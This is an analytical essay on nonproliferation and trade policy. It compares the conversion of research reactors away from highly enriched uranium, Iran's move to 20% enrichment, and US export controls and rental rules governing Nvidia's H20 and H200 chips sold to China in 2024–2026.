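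The amendment also set back conversion. The producing countries had been close to agreeing how to proceed, but the talks broke down and officials shelved their draft international guidelines on HEU. South Africa went ahead anyway, even though it had its own HEU and did not depend on American exports. With American financial support, its producer began shipping molybdenum-99 made from LEU in 2010.

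The 2005 law also commissioned a study from the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in 2009 that producers could convert and that converting would probably raise their costs only modestly. Congress reversed course in the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which became law in January 2013. The act banned HEU exports for isotope production after seven years, but let the energy secretary delay the ban by up to six years if needed to prevent a shortage for patients. It also supported new American production without HEU. Separately, Medicare, the federal health insurance program, began paying hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without HEU.

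The energy secretary delayed the ban once, in 2020, and it took effect in January 2022 after the government certified that supplies were sufficient. Canada had by then stopped regular production without converting. The Dutch producer switched to LEU targets in 2018, and the Belgian producer completed its switch in 2023. Munich had to convert only once someone had produced a suitable fuel. Under the 2012 act, however, the ban would take effect unless the government found a shortage, which gave producers a commercial reason to finish the conversion work themselves.

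### American use of HEU

Foreign operators often complained that the United States asked them to give up a fuel it kept using. NEI Magazine blamed Munich's decision partly on the Department of Energy's plans for the Advanced Neutron Source, a large HEU reactor that the department cancelled in 1995. The magazine also reported in the late 1990s that the department had told operators who asked for LEU so they could convert that it could sell them only HEU.

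NEI Magazine accused the United States of ignoring its own rule that exempt reactors should use fuel as close to 20% enrichment as possible. It argued that the most demanding reactors could have run on silicide fuel enriched to 30% or less. The charge is fair for the reactors at MIT, Missouri and NIST, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses, but weaker for HFIR and the Advanced Test Reactor, which belong to the Department of Energy and fell outside the rule.

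American officials have usually answered that these reactors will convert once a suitable fuel is qualified. That answer became less convincing in 2025, when the department proposed to stop funding the work of qualifying one.

The department has also planned a new HEU reactor, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment at Idaho National Laboratory, with the energy company Southern Company and the reactor developer TerraPower. The reactor would test a design with fuel dissolved in molten salt. It would need more than 600 kg of weapon-grade uranium, enough for about fifty critical masses with a thick reflector. In 2023 a group of former officials and nonproliferation specialists urged the department to redesign the experiment for LEU. They argued that an American civilian reactor using weapon-grade uranium would give other governments an excuse to build their own.

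Officials replied that HEU allows a much smaller experiment, that the experiment would run only briefly on a well-guarded government site, and that later commercial reactors would use less enriched fuel. These are real advantages, and the risk of theft at Idaho is probably low. But Munich also chose HEU to keep its core small, and Russia also relies on guards. The department cannot easily reject these arguments from other countries when it makes them itself.

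### The Tehran reactor

Iran's case began with a successful conversion. The United States supplied the 5-megawatt Tehran Research Reactor in 1967, along with about 5.5 kg of uranium enriched to 93%, under an agreement with Iran and the IAEA. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel, and Iran then hired the Argentine company INVAP to redesign the core for LEU. A second agreement through the IAEA, concluded in 1988, allowed Argentina to supply about 116 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20%, which arrived in 1993.

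By 2009 this fuel was running low, and in June Iran asked the IAEA to help it find a new supplier. The request gave the United States, Russia and France a chance to reduce Iran's large stock of uranium enriched to about 3.5%, which it had built up in defiance of the UN Security Council. In October the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed that Iran send 1,200 kg of this uranium to Russia for further enrichment, after which France would make it into fuel for the Tehran reactor. Iran would have received about 120 kg of fuel and given up roughly three-quarters of its stock. The remainder would have been too little for a bomb, even if Iran enriched it further.

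Iranian negotiators at first seemed to accept the idea, but Iranian politicians from several factions attacked it. Iran then asked to hand over its uranium in stages, or to exchange it inside Iran when the fuel arrived. The other governments refused because they wanted most of the uranium out of the country quickly.

Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20% in February 2010. The IAEA had asked Iran to wait until the agency could adjust its inspections, according to its safeguards report of 18 February 2010. When inspectors reached the Natanz pilot plant on 10 February, operators told them that enrichment had started the previous evening.

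In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to agree to store 1,200 kg of its uranium in Turkey in return for fuel. The United States, Russia and France objected because Iran's stock had grown, so 1,200 kg was by then only about half of it, and because Iran intended to keep enriching to 20%. The Security Council imposed new sanctions in June.

Iran says it had no choice but to enrich uranium to 20% itself. It needed the reactor to make medical isotopes and had asked openly for fuel that many countries buy without difficulty. It also had reason to distrust a promise of later delivery. Iranian officials said the United States had taken payment for reactor fuel before 1979 and never delivered it. In September 2011 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offered to stop enriching to 20% if other countries sold Iran the fuel. They did not accept, so nobody found out whether he could have carried out the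 offer.

Western governments suspected that the reactor was an excuse. Enriching to 20% took Iran most of the way to weapon-grade uranium, and Iran could not yet make the reactor's fuel plates when it began. In 2011 it announced that it would triple production and move it to Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain. By the time Iran stopped in January 2014, under an interim agreement with six governments, it had made about 448 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to this level, according to the IAEA's February 2014 report. The compound is about 68% uranium by weight, so this contained around 303 kg of uranium, about 2.6 times what Argentina had supplied to run the reactor for well over a decade.

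The fuel shortage was real, and Iran loaded its first home-made fuel into the reactor in 2012. A supply of fuel in 2009 would have removed Iran's best public justification for 20% enrichment. But the reactor's needs do not explain how much Iran produced or why it moved enrichment to a protected site. Most plausibly, the failed talks gave Iran a reason to start, and it continued mainly to gain bargaining power and come closer to being able to make a weapon.

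After the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. In March 2022 the IAEA reported that Iran had turned about 2 kg of its 60% uranium into isotope targets for the Tehran reactor, though nearly all Western producers had by then switched to LEU targets. Young Journalists Club's *از تولید رادیودارو تا توسعه فناوری هستهای با اورانیوم غنای ۶۰ درصد*, an Iranian news item on civilian uses for 60% uranium, defends such work and cites the 93% fuel at Germany's research reactor as evidence of a Western double standard.

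## How sellers, buyers and governments treated downgraded chips

Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, and in 2026 they tried to buy large numbers of the much stronger H200. They could afford the chips, but either Washington or Beijing usually obstructed the sales. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, just as Beijing began to discourage them. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had not let them into the mainland.

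### The H20 in 2024 and 2025

SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20 chips in 2024. At about $12,000 each, the price given by IFP, they would have brought in $12 billion. That is roughly 70% of the $17.1 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported from China, including Hong Kong, in its financial year to January 2025. China accounted for 13% of the company's revenue that year.

The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped this trade almost immediately. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to 27 April and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, since few customers outside China had reason to buy a downgraded chip.

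Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration quietly reversed its policy three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. American officials linked the decision to trade talks in which they were seeking rare-earth magnets from China. BIS had justified its controls on security grounds, but the administration was now using one of them as leverage in those talks.

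In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China, or about $1,800 on a $12,000 chip. The legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Late that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to implement the arrangement. The payment also did nothing to reduce the military risk of the sales.

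By then Beijing had started to object. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain alleged back doors in the H20, and Nvidia denied they existed. In August officials pressed companies to justify buying the H20 instead of a domestic chip. In September the regulator told the largest firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter to July 2025, and total H20 sales of about $50 million for the next quarter. Even if all of that came from China, the US government's 15% would have been about $7.5 million.

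### The H200 in 2026

After meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. The government also raised its share to 25% and began collecting it through a tariff on the chips, which Nvidia had to route through the United States (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). A tariff on imports avoids the ban on taxing exports, at least formally.

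A Chinese company could use an H200 in China only after Nvidia had applied for a licence, BIS had approved it, Nvidia had shipped the chip and the Chinese authorities had let it into the country. The number of chips fell sharply between the first step and the last.

| Stage | Chips | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | more than 3.4 million | Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs, applications to May 2026 |
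| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | the same two chips, as of 11 May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | H200s, early November 2026 |
| Admitted to the mainland | about 10,000 per company | H200s, several large internet companies, by November 2026 |

The first two figures come from licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the export control law. The approvals covered 21 applications, but an approval does not necessarily mean a completed sale, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI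 Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records label the entries "Approved, not shipped".

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that the sellers requested, but it approved some buyers' orders in full. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Tencent (150,000 chips), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000) received approval for everything they sought. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, and the shortfall accounts for about a third of all the chips that BIS did not approve.

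Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, and all four are on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. His criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, because the Pentagon added them to the list in February 2026, withdrew the listing, and restored it only in June, after the approvals. It applies fully to Tencent, the largest buyer of the four, which had been on the list since January 2025.

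Deliveries of the H200 began late. About ten Chinese companies had permission to buy it by May 2026, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who runs BIS, told the House committee that very few chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, a quantity he called "trivial" (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That figure is lower than the 150,000 that BIS approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

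The estimate of 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong is the least certain figure in the table. It comes from two unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of those chips must have arrived within four months. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express notes that this sum covers every licensed product in the H200's generation. In the previous quarter, sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

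If the figure is right, the stockpile of 600,000 H200s has the arithmetic throughput of about 4 million H20s, four times the number that Nvidia sold in 2024. US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS would count these chips as exports to China, even though mainland companies could not install them at home.

### Rented chips and Nvidia's halt

Chinese companies could use accelerators without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips while demand in China fell. Operators in those four countries built data centres and sold computing time to Chinese customers over the internet. In 2023 BIS had restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether this covered renting out a chip.

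On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access that caps the computing power a data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS says the 2023 wording already covered rentals. Lawyers at National Law Review find this surprising, because BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce related restrictions on cloud services. Companies that built data centres in the meantime could have broken a rule that BIS had not clearly stated.

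The new rule also applies to chips that are already running. An existing data centre that wants to keep serving Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad. The firm adds that the rule's text does not make clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. A data centre that rents 200 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies would be well below the limit on the first reading and far above it on the second.

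Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence regardless of the data centre's size, because BIS considers smuggling more likely there. The Vanguard USA reports an exception for chips going to US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions among the possible measures.

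Renting probably mattered more to Chinese companies than the licensed H200s did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Licensed sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year at their October rate. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and threatened unspecified countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

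The day after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia could still have used its licences. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped.

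US policy still allows the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions now that the government had curtailed remote access. The following week, the government added to a trade blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it was investigating over possible diversion of chips to China (Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*).

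### Why Beijing refused chips it could have had

Beijing said it objected to the H20 on security grounds. Its internet regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location, and claimed that the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nobody has publicly shown that the H20 contains such technology. But American researchers were openly proposing to build location checks and operating licences into future chips, which gave a foreign government a plausible reason to worry about later models.

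Security concerns explain China's treatment of the H200 less well. CNA cites a July report in The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies they could buy limited quantities for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and the officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. If Beijing had seriously suspected a back door in the H200, it probably would not have let the country's leading developers train their models on it. The policy makes more sense as support for domestic chipmakers, because it allows foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserves much of the remaining market for Huawei and its domestic rivals.

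But the two motives overlap. The US government had cut off H20 exports within days in April 2025. Another decision like that could hurt a company that runs its services on American chips, and a government that relies on those services, even if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

This policy was expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers also went back to weaker products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each, close to what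 an H20 cost. The cards may not all be delivered, and Beijing had blocked a similar card in 2025, but the orders suggest that large Chinese companies still wanted downgraded chips when they could not get better ones.

### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese developers using American technology. Programmers mostly use CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, to write AI software for its chips, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Kessler argued in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Dwarkesh Patel in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

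The behaviour of Chinese buyers supports part of this. They were willing to pay three times the earlier price for an H200 server, and CNA attributes some of the chip's appeal for training to Nvidia's software. But dependence is useful to Washington only if Beijing lets it continue. Lutnick had announced the aim on television, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to limit imports before the dependence set in, and within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.

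Sales might also deprive Huawei of revenue that it would otherwise spend on better chips. This works only if the buyer of an Nvidia chip would have bought a Huawei chip instead. For most of 2025, Huawei seems to have had more demand than it could meet. In June, Kessler told Congress that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Either figure is far below the million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024.

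As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, an imported H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power and takes little revenue from Huawei. The argument for using exports to limit Huawei's revenue becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows, because an Nvidia sale is then more likely to replace a Huawei one. But Beijing has been steering inference work to domestic chips, so it can protect Huawei's sales even when chips are plentiful.

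The remaining argument is that Chinese revenue pays for American research. This argument was strong in 2024, when Nvidia earned more in China than the $12.9 billion it spent on research and development worldwide, but it was weak by late 2026. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October quarter was 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company made $65.3 billion in profit that quarter. Kress said Nvidia had such a backlog of orders for its newest chips that even the remote-access rule would not reduce its total revenue. Nvidia can sell everything it makes, so it does not need the Chinese market to pay for its next design, though this could change if demand elsewhere weakens.

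### The case against selling

Opponents start from China's shortage of computing power. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its "foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The H200 is not the most advanced chip, but Chinese alternatives cannot yet match some of its capabilities. The stockpile in Hong Kong is about as large as Huawei's planned output of 910Cs for 2026, and each H200 is considerably more powerful than a 910C. Letting the stockpile into China would therefore probably have added more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make that year.

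Huawei also relied heavily on foreign factories. Gregory Allen reported in March 2025 that the company had obtained more than 2 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite US rules against it. A 910C contains two dies, so this stock could supply up to a million chips. Huawei's 2025 sales therefore overstate how many chips China could make unaided, and they may be a poor guide to how many it will make once the Taiwanese dies run out.

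A sale to a Chinese company can also help the military. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army had bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) repeats the report, which shows that the conditions on buyers could fail within months of the first deliveries.

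The shortage argument also has a weakness. Refusing to sell the H200 denies computing power to Chinese developers only if they cannot get it elsewhere, and until November 2026 they could rent better chips abroad. A study described in The Indian Express also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns cannot show where those chips were or who owned them. But if the finding holds, some of the strongest Chinese developers had access to chips better than the H200 despite a ban on direct sales.

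On balance, the events of 2025 and 2026 support the opponents more than the supporters. China was short of computing power, its companies would have used the chips, and its government was working to prevent lasting dependence. Washington would have gained mostly money from further H200 sales, at a time when Nvidia did not need the money. But the opponents' policy depended on closing the rental market, which BIS did not clearly do until more than four years after the first controls.

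### Did the controls cause China's chip effort?

China began developing its own chips before the export controls, though critics often say the controls created the Chinese competitor they were meant to hold back. The Chinese government set up its main semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 accelerator in 2019. These dates don't show what China would have done without American pressure, because the United States was already restricting Huawei by 2019, and in 2020 it moved to cut the company off from TSMC's factories.

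The controls of 2022 and 2023 probably brought Huawei more customers, because they removed the best foreign chips from the legal market and gave companies that had always bought from Nvidia a reason to try something else. It is unknown how many customers they added. ChatGPT came out the month after the first controls and raised demand for accelerators everywhere, so Huawei would have sold more chips anyway. The same controls also kept advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, which limited how many accelerators Huawei could produce.

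Washington's reversals are better evidence on a narrower question, whether renewed sales would slow China's domestic chip effort. The United States reopened H20 sales in July 2025 and H200 sales that December, and both times Beijing limited purchases. A supplier that has cut off its customers evidently cannot restore the old relationship just by offering to sell again. This doesn't show that uninterrupted sales from 2022 would also have failed, because the interruption was one reason for Beijing's distrust.

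### The two bargains

The United States offered reactor operators fuel, money and waste removal to accept low-enriched uranium, while Chinese companies had to pay for their downgraded chips. Reactor operators and the US government also shared some goals, since neither gained from the theft of reactor fuel. Nvidia and its Chinese customers both wanted the chip sales, but the US government wanted to limit what those customers could do with AI, while the Chinese government wanted them to do more.

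Reactor operators had cared a great deal about whether their competitors would convert too. Chinese AI companies' American competitors could buy Nvidia's best chips without limit, and the export controls were partly meant to keep those competitors ahead. BIS wanted the exported chips to perform worse, whereas lost performance had been an unwanted side effect of the reactor program.

The terms for chips also changed much faster. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the United States stopped H20 sales, reopened them, demanded a share of the revenue, allowed a far stronger chip in return for a larger share, and restricted rentals. Reactor operators did not always have a reliable partner either, but Congress left the Schumer Amendment's condition on HEU supply unchanged for thirteen years, which gave operators time to plan around it.

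Chinese buyers had some say in the terms. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of an Nvidia lawyer's December 2026 testimony, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed licence conditions in early 2026. Nvidia then obtained edits from Alibaba and ByteDance and passed their position on to US agencies. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits, and it replied that discussing conditions with applicants was longstanding practice. American officials had negotiated terms with reactor operators for decades, but similar talks with Chinese technology companies drew suspicion in Congress because the controls exist to hold China back.

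Both China and Iran had seen an American supplier stop deliveries, and both used the risk of another cutoff to justify making the product at home. But Iran asked for reactor fuel and could not agree on terms, whereas China turned down most of the chips that Washington had approved. Iran's enrichment also defied the Security Council and went well beyond its reactor's needs. No international agreement forbids China from making accelerators, and in 2026 its companies still wanted many more than its factories could supply.
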